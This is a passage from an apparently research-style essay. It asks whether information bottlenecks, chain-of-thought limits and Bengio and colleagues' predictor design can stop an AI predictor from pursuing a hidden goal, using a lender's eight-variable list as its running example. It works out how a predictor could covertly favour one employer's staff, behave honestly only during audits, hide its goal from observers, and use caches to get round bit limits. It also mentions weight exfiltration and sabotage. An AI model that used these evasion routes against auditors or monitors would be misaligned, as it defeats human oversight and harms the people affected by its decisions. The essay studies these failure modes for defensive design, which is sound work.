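$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k)$$

Here $z_k$ is the $k$-th sampled set of truth values. Suppose the Explainer proposes only "The applicant has a steady income". The predictor gives this statement an 80% probability of being true, and puts the chance of repayment at 75% if it is true and 25% if it is false. The average is $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65$. The system can return the statement along with the forecast, so a reader can see what the 65% depends on.

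### Its reply on latent knowledge

A model's stated reasons may not match what it has worked out internally. Researchers call the problem of getting at that internal knowledge *eliciting latent knowledge*, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as an objection to their own safety case.

They reply that training penalises probabilities that don't fit together, so a rationale that merely looks plausible should be penalised. In the example, to report 78% instead of 65%, a predictor would have to change one of its other numbers. It could put the chance of repayment with a steady income at 91%, but the training data would contradict that. They also argue that if the predictor can put a piece of knowledge into words, an auditor can ask about it. They expect that an openly agentic explanation would appear in the statements that the Explainer samples, where an auditor could find it.

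The consistency check has a gap because the final step in the formula above still has access to $x$, the whole application, and the definition of the Explainer does not require the predictor to ignore it. Among people with steady incomes, the predictor could give a 91% chance of repayment only to those who work for the favoured company, and only that company's borrowers could prove the figure wrong. The lender's second stage has no access to the employer, so it could do this only if the eight values revealed the employer.

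Bengio and colleagues accept that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since the network could still hold beliefs that no statement expresses. They still worry that an optimiser somewhere in the network's weights could produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such an optimiser would have to either be visible in the explanations or make many coordinated errors, and that training is unlikely to produce such errors.

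The meanings of the statements could also change. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) was asked after a talk which part of the programme might prove hardest. He said he couldn't completely rule out the variables' meanings drifting, and suggested testing whether they still match what an ordinary language model would understand by the same words. The later paper gives a reason to expect little drift. The words "steady income" appear in many kinds of record, including payslips, paraphrases, translations and other people's claims. If the predictor gave the words a private meaning, it would fit most of these records badly, and the predictor would need a longer and less general description of the world to accommodate it. Bengio and colleagues present this as a premise that experiments should test.

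The design's protection comes from the consistency of the probabilities and the shared meaning of words, not from a capacity limit. It would work in much the same way with eight hundred statements as with eight. The Explainer proposes only a few because averaging over all statements would take too much computation, but it could propose more, and it can propose several sets for the same question.

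*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) describes a language model that has been built and that comes closer to having a capacity limit. The model writes a chain of thought of limited length and then has to answer from that text alone, without seeing the question again. Training raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 19.6% to 57.1%. On average, it came within about 3 to 4 percentage points of a version without this restriction. Corrupting the chain of thought hurt it more than it hurt the unrestricted version, which is good evidence that its answers depended on the text.

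The method discourages hidden codes partly by penalizing drift from the original model's way of writing. The length limit may do less, because if it exceeds the question's length, the model can copy the whole question into its chain of thought, and the bottleneck then excludes none of it.

### Limiting depth and limiting capacity

The comparison with language models is loose in an important way, because limited depth makes a model use its chain of thought, while limited capacity only restricts how much goes through the inspected variables. The computation before and after those variables remains unrestricted.

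The lender's first stage could be a network of any depth. It could identify the employer, estimate how far it can raise a forecast before an auditor notices, choose which of the eight answers to falsify, and then pass on eight bits. The inspector would see only those bits, not the computation behind them. In the remainder puzzle, a model that has to write leaves 70 and 5 on the page before reaching 42, while a predictor with a capacity limit can do all three rounds internally and output only the 42.

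The incentives also differ, because a model that runs out of depth does better by writing more, while a predictor that runs out of capacity has to be selective about what it keeps.

A limit on information can force a model to write if the limit applies to the hidden routes. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) uses a theoretical model in which a transformer can pass only so much information between parts of its input in a single step. If a problem needs more than that, the transformer has to write intermediate tokens to solve it. To get this effect, the lender would have to restrict the two stages instead of the list, for example by giving each stage only a few layers and letting them exchange as many readable notes as they need.

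If there are no side channels, a capacity limit does guarantee the lender that the forecast doesn't depend on anything the eight values leave out. A chain of thought gives no such guarantee. Text is the only route from a transformer's last layer back to its first, but later tokens also draw on stored activations, so the answer can depend on things the model never wrote down.

In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built models that return the whole top-layer activation to the bottom of the stack at each step, along with the chosen token. With a billion parameters, their model matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. In early results, it also often wrote shorter reasoning. The model relied less on the words it wrote, though they were as readable as before.

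### How many bits a chain of thought carries

Some arithmetic shows how narrow each channel is. The mixture-of-experts model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936 and represents it internally with 2,048 numbers. If each of those numbers takes 16 bits, the capacities compare as follows:

| Channel | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|
| The lender's eight variables | 8 bits |
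| One token, $\log_2 151{,}936$ | about 17 bits |
| One activation, $2{,}048 \times 16$ | 32,768 bits |
| 10,000 tokens | about 172,000 bits |

An activation can carry about 1,900 times as much information as a token. This ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because a network may not use every number in the activation or every bit of each number. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) counts only the numbers that matter and the values that a network can tell apart. If 200 of the 2,048 numbers mattered and the network could distinguish 16 values of each, an activation would carry 800 bits, still about 46 times as much as a token.

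Over a whole answer, however, ten thousand tokens can carry five times as much information as the full activation, and more than 20,000 times as much as the lender's list. A long chain of thought is thus very wide, measured in bits per case. People can read it because of the language it uses, not because it is small, so the success of chain-of-thought monitoring is poor evidence that shrinking a bottleneck makes it more readable.

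A limit on the number of bits can still rule out some bad designs. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a system that translates each final activation into a block of text, then translates the text back into an activation before continuing. If the blocks are long enough to reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, the system works just like one that passes activations directly, even though all its reasoning formally passes through language. At 17 bits per token, about 1,900 tokens could hold one activation in full. Much shorter blocks couldn't, unless the activation held far less information than its nominal size suggests.

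### Defining a readable bottleneck by its bit rate

Sheffield and colleagues considered going further, with a simpler rule that would count as interpretable any point where the model outputs only a few bits at a time, whatever those bits mean. An engineer could check this without knowing how the model was trained. Their own rule depends on pre-training and takes judgement to apply to a new architecture.

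The simpler rule would exclude models that pass whole activations back to themselves. But it would allow *abstract chain of thought*, in which developers add new tokens to a model's vocabulary and train the model to reason with them, without tying them to any human language. Each token carries as few bits as an English one, but a reader can't understand it. Sheffield and colleagues consider this unfortunate but perhaps tolerable. They think passing activations may become useful well before invented languages do, in which case the rule would still exclude the designs that developers are most likely to use.

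Caching can also defeat the rule. Models routinely store intermediate results to avoid computing them again. One forward pass could compute thousands of extra bits and cache them, and the next several thousand passes could read them out a few at a time without doing any new work. Every pass would stay within the limit, yet the system may work just like one with no limit. With the figures above, a model could read out a complete activation in about 1,900 steps of 17 bits each.

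Banning caches would be unreasonable, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest two other remedies. One is to cap the total bits that pass through the bottlenecks at a fixed fraction of the total computation. The other is to require that no token takes more than a fixed multiple of the average computation per token. Both need carefully chosen thresholds, because a cap that is too strict would ban the smallest of the large models, and a robot that reacts in real time may legitimately need bursts of computation and a lot of output.

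Caches can also undermine a limit on depth. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) discusses Huginn, a looped transformer that can reuse its cache slots. If Huginn runs ten loops per token but has only five slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The first loop of the next token can then read a result from a late loop of the previous token. Reasoning can therefore continue from one token to the next without passing through the text.

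Spreading a message over many steps within a case wouldn't get around the lender's limit, because the limit applies to the whole case. Spreading it over many cases might work if the second stage remembered earlier applicants, since a thousand of them could provide up to 8,000 bits. Bengio and colleagues rule this out for their predictor by making it stateless, which means that its answer depends only on the current query.

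A very tight bit limit could also make the contents harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues mention a theoretical argument that a model allowed very little output has an incentive to pack as much as possible into each token, which could teach it to hide information in ordinary-looking text. They don't know whether this argument is stronger than those on the other side. Ordinary language does use more tokens than the information requires. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), an AI agent had to remember between 110 and 281 bits of information, which would fit in 7 to 17 tokens. Plain language took about 20 tokens for each component of that information before a model could decode it reliably. A compact code took about 10.5 tokens per component, but models decoded it less reliably.

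Named yes/no variables avoid this problem because the designers fix the names in advance and only the values pass through. But the extra words in ordinary language help a reader notice errors. If a page of reasoning mentions a steady income and then six months without work, the reader can see the contradiction. An inspector who doubts a single "yes" under "steady income" has little to compare it with and has to go back to the application.

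## How much information a hidden goal needs

To favour one company's staff, the lender's predictor needs the goal, the facts about each applicant that bear on it, and a plan for turning those facts into a more favourable forecast. The goal and the plan can stay the same for every applicant, so only the facts need to vary, and they take very few bits to encode.

### What stays in the weights

Write $G$ for the favoured company. It is the same company every time, so $G$ has one value with probability 1, and learning that value gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so for any bottleneck $Z$,

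$$I(G;Z) \le H(G) = 0$$

This holds however many variables are on the list. Training stored the preference in the weights, so the lender could cut the list to a single variable without changing the preference.

The first stage never has to send the second stage the identity of the company the predictor favours. Training adjusts the two stages together, so the rule and any private convention about what a "yes" means are already in place when the first application arrives. An inspector who doesn't know the company is missing about 10 bits if it could be any of 1,000 employers, but those bits measure the inspector's ignorance rather than the information that must pass between the stages.

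The bottleneck only has to carry $E$, whether this applicant works for the company. One bit is always enough for that. If one applicant in 20 works there, the average information needed is $0.05 \times 4.32 + 0.95 \times 0.074 \approx 0.29$ bits, less than 4% of the bottleneck's capacity.

A more elaborate goal does not necessarily need more bits. Suppose the predictor favours people whose employer supplies the company, but only if they also seem unlikely to complain about a refusal. The first stage can work that out internally and pass on one bit, meaning "favour" or "don't". If the plan calls for four different sizes of boost, the message takes 2 bits. A forecast rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so the first stage could compute the biased forecast itself and send it in $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits. No goal that works through a single forecast of this kind can need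 more than that per case.

Some hidden goals need no extra bits because they use information the task already requires. A predictor that estimates whether an action will cause harm has to carry information about harm through its bottleneck. A predictor with the hidden goal of letting harmful actions through uses the same information, but reports a low number where it should report a high one. Any capacity limit tight enough to exclude this information would also make the predictor useless.

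When bits do run short, a goal can still be partly achieved. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) describes how a learning agent has to acquire less information the further it is allowed to fall short of the best possible behaviour. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) conversely defines the smallest average shortfall that an agent should expect if it can use only $R$ bits. Both draw on rate-distortion theory, which gives a simple answer for a yes/no fact like $E$. A predictor that ignored employers would misclassify all the company's staff, who make up 5% of applicants. To halve that error rate, it needs about $0.29 - 0.17 = 0.12$ bits per applicant, where 0.17 is the entropy of a fact that is true 2.5% of the time. This is less than half the 0.29 bits it would need to eliminate the errors.

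### Why a short message defeats a low capacity

Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago. A *covert channel* is a communication channel that a computer system was not designed to have. For example, a program with access to secret files might signal to a program without access by varying how long it takes to acknowledge a message. Analysts used to judge how dangerous such a channel was by its capacity, by which they meant its long-run rate in bits per unit of time. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that capacity alone is not enough to judge the danger.

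Their main example is a channel that slows down as it goes. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock to send, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending $n$ bits takes $2^n - 1$ ticks, so the long-run rate is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0$$

This channel delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks, even though its capacity is zero by the usual measure. A channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

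Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. It specifies the length in bits, transmission time and fidelity of a leaked message that a system's owner will tolerate. The right limits depend on how sensitive the message is.

The lender's limit caps each case rather than the long-run rate, so it is stricter than the measure they criticised, but it has the same weakness. The message is at most one bit long and has to be sent within one application, and any bottleneck wide enough for the lender's own task has room for it. Cutting the list from eight variables to four would halve the capacity, but the message would still fit.

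Fidelity looks more promising, since the lender could add noise. Moskowitz and Kang calculate how much noise slows a shared database in which an update succeeds only if every user with a copy agrees. A spy among the users can send a 1 by vetoing the update and a 0 by agreeing to it. Random vetoes make some 0s look like 1s, but they also delay honest updates. With 15 users who each veto at random 10% of the time, an update takes about 5 attempts on average. At 30%, it takes about 210.

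Adding noise would also work poorly for the lender. Suppose the guarantor variable secretly marks the company's staff, a mark adds 8 percentage points to the forecast, and the lender flips each of the eight variables at random in 10% of cases. Each variable can then carry at most 0.53 bits, so total capacity falls from 8 bits to about 4.2. Staff get an average boost of 7.2 points, and everyone else gets 0.8 by accident. Staff therefore keep a 6.4-point advantage, 80% of the original, even though capacity has fallen by nearly half. The preference gains a little from each applicant, so it can still have most of its effect when many individual marks are wrong.

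### Two experiments on goals and information

Two older studies in reinforcement learning measured how much information an agent's behaviour carries about its goal. In both, the researchers drew a new goal at the start of each episode, so the goal had entropy and they could penalise the agent for revealing it.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid. The target was either the top left corner or the top right, with equal probability, so the goal was worth exactly 1 bit. The agent knew which corner counted. Training maximised

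$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, I(A;G \mid S)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $I(A;G \mid S)$ is the number of bits that the agent's next move $A$ gives about the goal $G$ to someone who already knows its position $S$. A positive $\beta$ rewards the agent for giving the goal away, and a negative $\beta$ rewards it for hiding the goal.

An agent that starts in the middle of the bottom row needs six moves to reach either top corner. With a positive $\beta$, its first move is sideways, which reveals the goal. With a negative $\beta$, it climbs four squares to the top before turning, so an observer learns nothing about the goal until the fifth move. Both routes are equally short, so hiding the goal does not reduce the reward. Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent that had to infer the goal by watching the first. The second agent took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first agent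 hid it than when the first agent shared it.

In a second game, the agent could fetch a key that opened only one door, which revealed its goal, or take a longer path to a master key that opened both. Agents trained without the information term, which penalized revealing the goal, always took the shorter path, and the observer beat or tied them almost every time. With the term, the agent learned to go for the master key in about half of the training runs, and the observer then won or tied much less than half the time.

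In these games, low mutual information between the moves and the goal limits how well anyone can guess the goal from the moves. If the moves carry zero bits about the goal, nobody can do better than chance. High mutual information does not ensure that an observer can work out the goal. As Strouse and colleagues point out, an observer with limited computing power may not be able to decode the information.

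*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) used the same expression with a penalty on goal information, but to train agents that learn habits useful for many goals and depart from them only when doing so is worthwhile. Its agent compresses the goal into an internal variable $Z$ and chooses its action from $Z$ and its current position. By the data processing inequality, the action can carry no more information about the goal than $Z$ does, so *InfoBot* penalised the goal information in $Z$. Yoshua Bengio, who now proposes the Scientist AI Predictor, was a co-author.

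The resulting agent uses its goal in only a few places, which Goyal and colleagues call *decision states*. They illustrate this with a T-shaped maze that has a possible goal at each end of the crossbar. On the way up the stem, the right move is the same for both goals. At the junction, the agent needs 1 bit of information about the goal. Past the junction, it needs no more because its position shows which way it turned. Over a 20-step walk, that averages 0.05 bits per step, although reaching the goal depends on the one step that uses the bit.

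The habits transferred well to new environments. After training on two-room mazes, the agent solved mazes with ten small rooms almost perfectly, while an ordinary agent solved fewer than half. When searching for an object in larger rooms than those used in training, it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 56% for the ordinary agent. An agent with the same architecture but no penalty succeeded only 44% of the time, so the gain came from limiting goal information.

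Later work focused more on decision states than on visibility. *IR-VIC* (2019) found similar states without giving the agent any external goals. It credits van Dijk and Polani with showing in 2011 that the minimum information an agent needs about its goal is useful for finding sub-goals. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) still cites InfoBot.

The two studies together are rather discouraging for the lender. The penalty that gave InfoBot good habits has the same form as the one that trained the grid agent to hide its goal. In both cases, penalizing goal information left the goal in place and confined its influence to the moments where it mattered most.

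A loan predictor under similar pressure could do the same. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a forecast of at least 75%. Raising one of the company's employees from 70% to 78% gets them a loan, but raising another from 40% to 48% changes nothing. If a fifth of the company's staff fall just below the cut-off, the predictor needs to mark only one applicant in 100, which takes an average of 0.08 bits per applicant. An auditor would then need about 13,000 applications, instead of 2,600, to collect the roughly 130 inflated forecasts that would expose the shift.

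The lender is also in a worse position than Goyal and colleagues. They supplied the goal themselves, so they could limit the capacity of the channel that carried it without restricting the rest of the agent's input. The lender doesn't know what the goal is, or even whether there is one, and so can only limit all of the input.

### The case that serious harm takes many errors

Bengio and colleagues argue that truly dangerous goals require a lot of information. They consider harms that would take either many forecasting errors or very large ones, excluding those that a single mistaken forecast could plausibly cause. To bring about such a harm, a predictor guarding an AI system would have to underestimate risk repeatedly, and its errors would have to be consistent with each other and with whatever cover story explains them.

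Their argument concerns how likely training is to produce such a predictor. They sort all possible predictors into bands by *loss*, the error score that training reduces, so that the predictors in one band are about equally far from honest. Within each band, they argue, very few have errors that line up to support a particular harm. They then prove that

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

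$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training multiplied it by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is expected to be small because the training method never rewards a predictor for what happens after its answers go out, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

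To illustrate the scale, they imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors in total. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume the errors are independent. This matters because a fixed goal would make them depend on each other. One rule in the weights, such as "rate this kind of reply as safe", produces all 10,000 errors together, and storing it uses none of the bottleneck's capacity. If one predictor in a million had such a rule, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required.

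They reply that the pattern is rare whatever produces it, including a goal-directed process inside the network, and that it raises the loss. The size of the increase depends on the goal, and they concede that the bound weakens if harmful errors line up with changes to the network that barely affect the loss. The loan preference comes close to that case. Suppose the loss for each forecast is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what actually happened. For an applicant with a true 70% chance of repaying, an honest forecast has an average loss of 0.881 bits and a forecast of 78% has an average loss of 0.906. If that difference of 0.025 bits affects one applicant in 100, the average loss rises by 0.00025 bits, which would be easy to miss among the ordinary errors of a trained network.

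Designers can penalize errors more heavily when they know what to look for. Bengio and colleagues do this by requiring training to give real weight to questions about the specified harm. This should help a predictor that guards against a named catastrophe, but it does not help a lender who never thought to ask about employers.

They also suggest testing the claim by training many predictors and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them.

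The argument is strongest against plans that fail if any step goes wrong. If noise let each signal arrive correctly 90% of the time, the company's staff would keep 80% of their advantage, but a plot that needed 100 separate approvals in a row would succeed only about once in 38,000 attempts. Favouring a company doesn't require every signal to arrive correctly, because each loan is a small success by itself.

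### Whether serious harm takes hard reasoning

Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control. But they expect some dangerous actions to need little reasoning, particularly as people routinely trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. A system that already has authority to release payments can do damage by wrongly approving one.

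The answer matters more for a chain of thought than for the lender's list, because even a difficult plan can be reduced to one bit in the list.

A goal can also be simple to carry out but require a lot of information, as copying data out does. Suppose a predictor's goal were to leak the weights of a model with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, to someone who could read its eight variables. At 8 bits per applicant, that would take two billion applications. A capacity limit gives strong protection in this case, even if nobody understands what the variables mean.

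### Cheap goals and expensive ones

The number of bits a goal needs therefore depends more on how much the output has to vary with the details of the case than on how harmful or clever the goal is. The figures below assume that the first stage can do whatever reasoning the plan requires.

| Goal | What must cross the bottleneck | Bits per case |
|---|---|---|
| Raise every forecast by five points | Nothing | 0 |
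| Favour the company's staff near the cut-off | Whether to favour this applicant | 0.08 |
| Favour all the company's staff | Whether the applicant works there | 0.29 |
| Act honestly only during audits | Whether this looks like an audit | At most 1 |
| Choose any whole-number forecast | The forecast | At most 6.7 |
| Write a persuasive letter around ten personal facts, each with 1,000 equally likely values | The ten facts | About 100 |
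| Leak the whole application | The application | Many thousands |

The audit row is the most worrying of those that need little information. Bengio and colleagues say their argument should cover systems that behave safely during evaluations and differently in deployment. Such behaviour may well require many coordinated errors, but a single yes/no fact switches them on and off.

The hidden goals that need a lot of information all need detailed outputs. A persuasive letter has to draw on the reader's circumstances, and a leak has to reproduce its source. A predictor that returns one number per case can do neither well, so its narrow output protects against these goals as much as the narrow list does.

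Biases like those researchers have already found in language models belong near the top of the table. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for them in lending, hiring and university admissions. Telling apart two applications that differ in one attribute takes at most one bit. Any bottleneck large enough to be useful to the lender can carry that bit, so a capacity limit can keep it out only if it has to compete for space with facts that predict repayment better.

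## What a capacity limit keeps and what it discards

When a bottleneck is too small to hold every fact about an applicant, the training loss determines which facts it keeps. Whether a capacity limit excludes a hidden goal therefore depends largely on whether the goal helps lower that loss.

### The information bottleneck method

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave this competition its standard mathematical form. One of their examples is speech. A recording takes far more bits to store than a transcript, so someone who only needs the words can throw most of the recording away. Someone who wants to identify the speaker has to keep different parts of it. Nothing in the sound itself settles which parts matter, so the method uses a second variable, $Y$, to define what is relevant. It then looks for the summary $Z$ of the input $X$ that minimises

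$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

In the lender's case:

- $X$ is the application and $Z$ the content of the bottleneck, as before.
- $Y$ is the outcome that training uses as its target, such as whether the applicant repaid. (Earlier, $Y$ stood for the forecast.)
- $I(X;Z)$, what the bottleneck keeps about the application, is the cost.
- $I(Z;Y)$, what the bottleneck reveals about the outcome, is the benefit.
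- $\beta$ is the exchange rate, meaning how many bits about the application are worth keeping to gain one bit about the outcome.

If $\beta$ is zero, every applicant gets the same summary. As $\beta$ grows, the summaries become more and more detailed.

Tishby and colleagues also worked out what the best summary looks like. The probability of giving application $x$ the summary $z$ is proportional to

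$$p(z)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid z)\,]\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far the odds of repayment for this applicant are from the average odds for everyone with that summary. Nothing else about the applicant appears in the formula. A nurse with a steady wage and a pensioner with large savings would get the same summary if each had an 80% chance of repaying. That is efficient, but it suits the lender badly, because an inspector wants to know why the forecast is 80%.

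### A version for neural networks

Mutual information is usually too hard to compute for inputs as complicated as images or bank statements. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that a network can be trained on. Their first stage doesn't produce a fixed code for each input. It produces the centre and spread of a bell curve, and the system draws $Z$ at random from that curve. A second stage predicts the label from $Z$. Training minimises the average of

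$$-\log q(y \mid z) \;+\; \beta\, D[\,p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\,]$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second measures how much the curve for this input differs from a fixed reference curve, $r(z)$, shared by all inputs. If every input got the reference curve, $Z$ would carry no information, so the second term penalizes the network for making inputs distinguishable. Here $\beta$ multiplies this penalty instead of the prediction term, so a large $\beta$ means more compression, the reverse of the original convention.

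Limiting the code's capacity reduced the error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from 1.38% to 1.13%. The error rose sharply once the code held fewer than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, too few to tell ten digits apart. The best results came when the code held between 10 and 100 bits, at least three times what is needed to identify the digit.

Alemi and colleagues point out that an earlier method for fair predictions required users to specify which parts of the input to ignore, whereas theirs can discover irrelevant parts by itself. This is attractive for a lender who has never thought about employers, but "irrelevant" means irrelevant to the training labels.

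### A penalty on the average and a cap on every case

The lender's list caps every applicant at 8 bits, whereas the information bottleneck method penalises an average. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that limiting the number of values $Z$ can take is one way to guarantee a cap. Strouse and Schwab's *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) takes an approach between the two, penalising the entropy of $Z$, which leads to a rule with no randomness.

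A penalty on the average is a weaker safeguard than it looks, partly because it penalises rare messages only lightly. A variable that marks the one applicant in 20 who works for the favoured company counts as only 0.29 bits under the penalty, while under the cap it takes up one of the eight places.

Second, designers may not be able to choose how much compression they get. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, studied the case where the input fully determines the label. This is true of most training sets, if only because each input appears once and has one label. They prove that a wide range of penalty strengths then give the same best solution, in which $Z$ copies the label. A designer who gradually raised the penalty would see no change and then a sudden collapse. They also show that if $Z$ can carry, on average, only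 half the label's information, one optimal but useless solution is to pass on the label in randomly chosen cases and a constant in the rest.

A cap also has a weakness. Unlike a penalty, which applies to every bit, a cap does nothing to reduce the information passing through the bottleneck until the bottleneck is full.

Penalizing $I(X;Z)$, the information the bottleneck $Z$ carries about the input $X$, only works if the network has some noise or rounding. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that for several common network designs, $I(X;Z)$ is infinite for almost any choice of weights if inputs vary continuously and the network adds no noise. The penalty then can't distinguish a good network from a bad one.

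### Spending one bit

Suppose the lender cuts its list to a single yes/no variable and lets training choose what to record there. Half of all applicants repay. Three facts compete for the place:

- "No missed payments in two years" matches the outcome for 90% of applicants, who either have a clean record and repay or have missed payments and default.
- "Three years at the same address" matches the outcome for 70%.
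- "Works for the favoured company" is true of one applicant in 20 and has nothing to do with repayment.

If a fact is true of half of all applicants and matches the outcome with probability $m$, it provides $1 - H(m)$ bits about the outcome, where $H(m)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $m$. The payment record provides $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits, the address provides $1 - 0.88 = 0.12$ bits, and the employer provides none.

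The best solution in training is to record the payment history. Mixing in the address or the employer would only make the variable less predictive. The original objective gives the same ranking. If we treat each fact as either wholly included or wholly left out, the payment record is worth the 1 bit it uses once $\beta$ exceeds $1/0.53 \approx 1.9$. The address by itself needs a $\beta$ above 8.4. The employer isn't worth keeping at any $\beta$, because it uses bits without improving the prediction.

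The employer must also be useless in combination with other facts. If the company deducted instalments from its employees' wages, a history of missed payments might barely help predict how they would repay this loan. Knowing the employer would then improve the forecast, even if the company's staff repaid at the average rate. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) calls such extra predictive power *synergy*.

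### When the labels favour the company

Suppose a branch manager with friends at the company has recorded all the company's staff as having repaid, whether or not they did, and the lender trains its model on these records. The table compares the information a single variable could pass to the second stage, assuming that the company's staff are otherwise like everyone else.

| What the variable records | Bits about true repayment | Bits about the altered records |
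|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Three years at the same address | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Works for the company | 0 | 0.05 |
| No missed payments, or works for the company | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The employer now carries some information about the label, but far too little to be given the single bit by itself. It can still share that bit with the payment record. The best variable that combines the two is "yes" for anyone who has a clean record or works for the company. If the lender had named this variable "no missed payments", an inspector who checked it against the applications would find it correct for 97.5% of applicants.

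With two variables, the preference would still be hidden. Keeping the mixed variable and adding the address would provide 0.58 bits about the altered records, assuming that address and payment record are unrelated once the outcome is known. Recording the employer and the true payment record separately would provide only 0.55 bits. With three variables, the employer, payment record and address can all be recorded separately, which provides 0.59 bits. So in this example, training favours hiding the preference inside another variable only when the limit is one or two variables.

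The limit works better against weak preferences. Suppose the manager altered only a few records, so that 58% of the company's staff appear to have repaid instead of 50%. The employer would provide only 0.0009 bits about the label, and mixing it into the payment record would increase the loss, so a one-bit list would leave the employer out. The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues measured in language models moved approval rates by only a few percentage points, so a tight enough limit might well remove biases of that size.

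A capacity limit keeps whatever lowers the training loss most for the space it takes. It therefore tends to remove a goal that training doesn't reward and keep one that training rewards strongly. Bengio and colleagues warn that training can itself reward answers that steer people. When it does, facts about what pleases evaluators help lower the loss, so the limit tends to keep them.

### Evidence from trained systems

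Researchers have used bottlenecks to remove unwanted influences, with results that broadly fit this pattern. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applied a bottleneck to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's replies. These models often reward irrelevant features, such as length. Adding the bottleneck consistently improved the language models trained on these scores. But the bottleneck can only remove features that don't help predict the raters' choices. If raters choose longer replies even when they are no more helpful, length does help predict those choices, so the training objective favors keeping it.

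*Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) tested compression separately from a training term that refers explicitly to the sensitive attribute, such as a person's group. Removing compression nearly quadrupled one measure of unfairness on one dataset. Removing the explicit term worsened the same measure by more than 30% on another. Compression clearly helped, but it didn't replace the explicit term, which the lender can't write for an attribute it doesn't suspect.

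A bottleneck can also keep information that predicts the label only by coincidence in the training data. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, discuss a network that learned to tell cows from camels by the background, because the cows in its training pictures stood on green pasture. If the animal's shape fully determines the label, the background adds nothing once the shape is known, so compression favors discarding it. They prove a version of this for linear classifiers, with restrictions on how new data may differ from the training data.

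A bottleneck alone fails if the shape doesn't determine the label. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of blurred pictures, where labellers may themselves rely on the background. In such cases, the same rule must also be required to work equally well in several training environments. Loans are similar because no list of facts fully determines who will repay, so almost any fact that happened to go with repayment in the lender's records could help predict it.

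A misleading feature may match the training labels perfectly. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) argues that no algorithm can then distinguish misleading features from legitimate ones using the training data alone. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the misleading feature dominates what a small network learns when its correlation with the labels is as strong as possible.

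Ordinary training might discard an unrewarded goal even without a capacity limit. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) reported that networks first learn to fit their labels and then enter a second phase, in which they forget irrelevant details of the input. Later experiments found that networks built from a different and very common kind of unit show no such phase and still do well on new data. The dispute continues. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes the training of language models as lossy compression, while *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) points to networks that perform well without compressing and others that compress and perform badly. A designer who wants irrelevant facts gone therefore can't rely on ordinary training to remove them.

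### How much room a limit leaves

A limit can also be too loose to remove anything. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a *nuisance* as a fact that affects the input but carries no information about the outcome. With honest labels, the applicant's employer is one. They prove that if $Z$ keeps everything in the input that bears on the outcome, then for any nuisance $N$,

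$$I(Z;N) \le I(X;Z) - I(X;Y)$$

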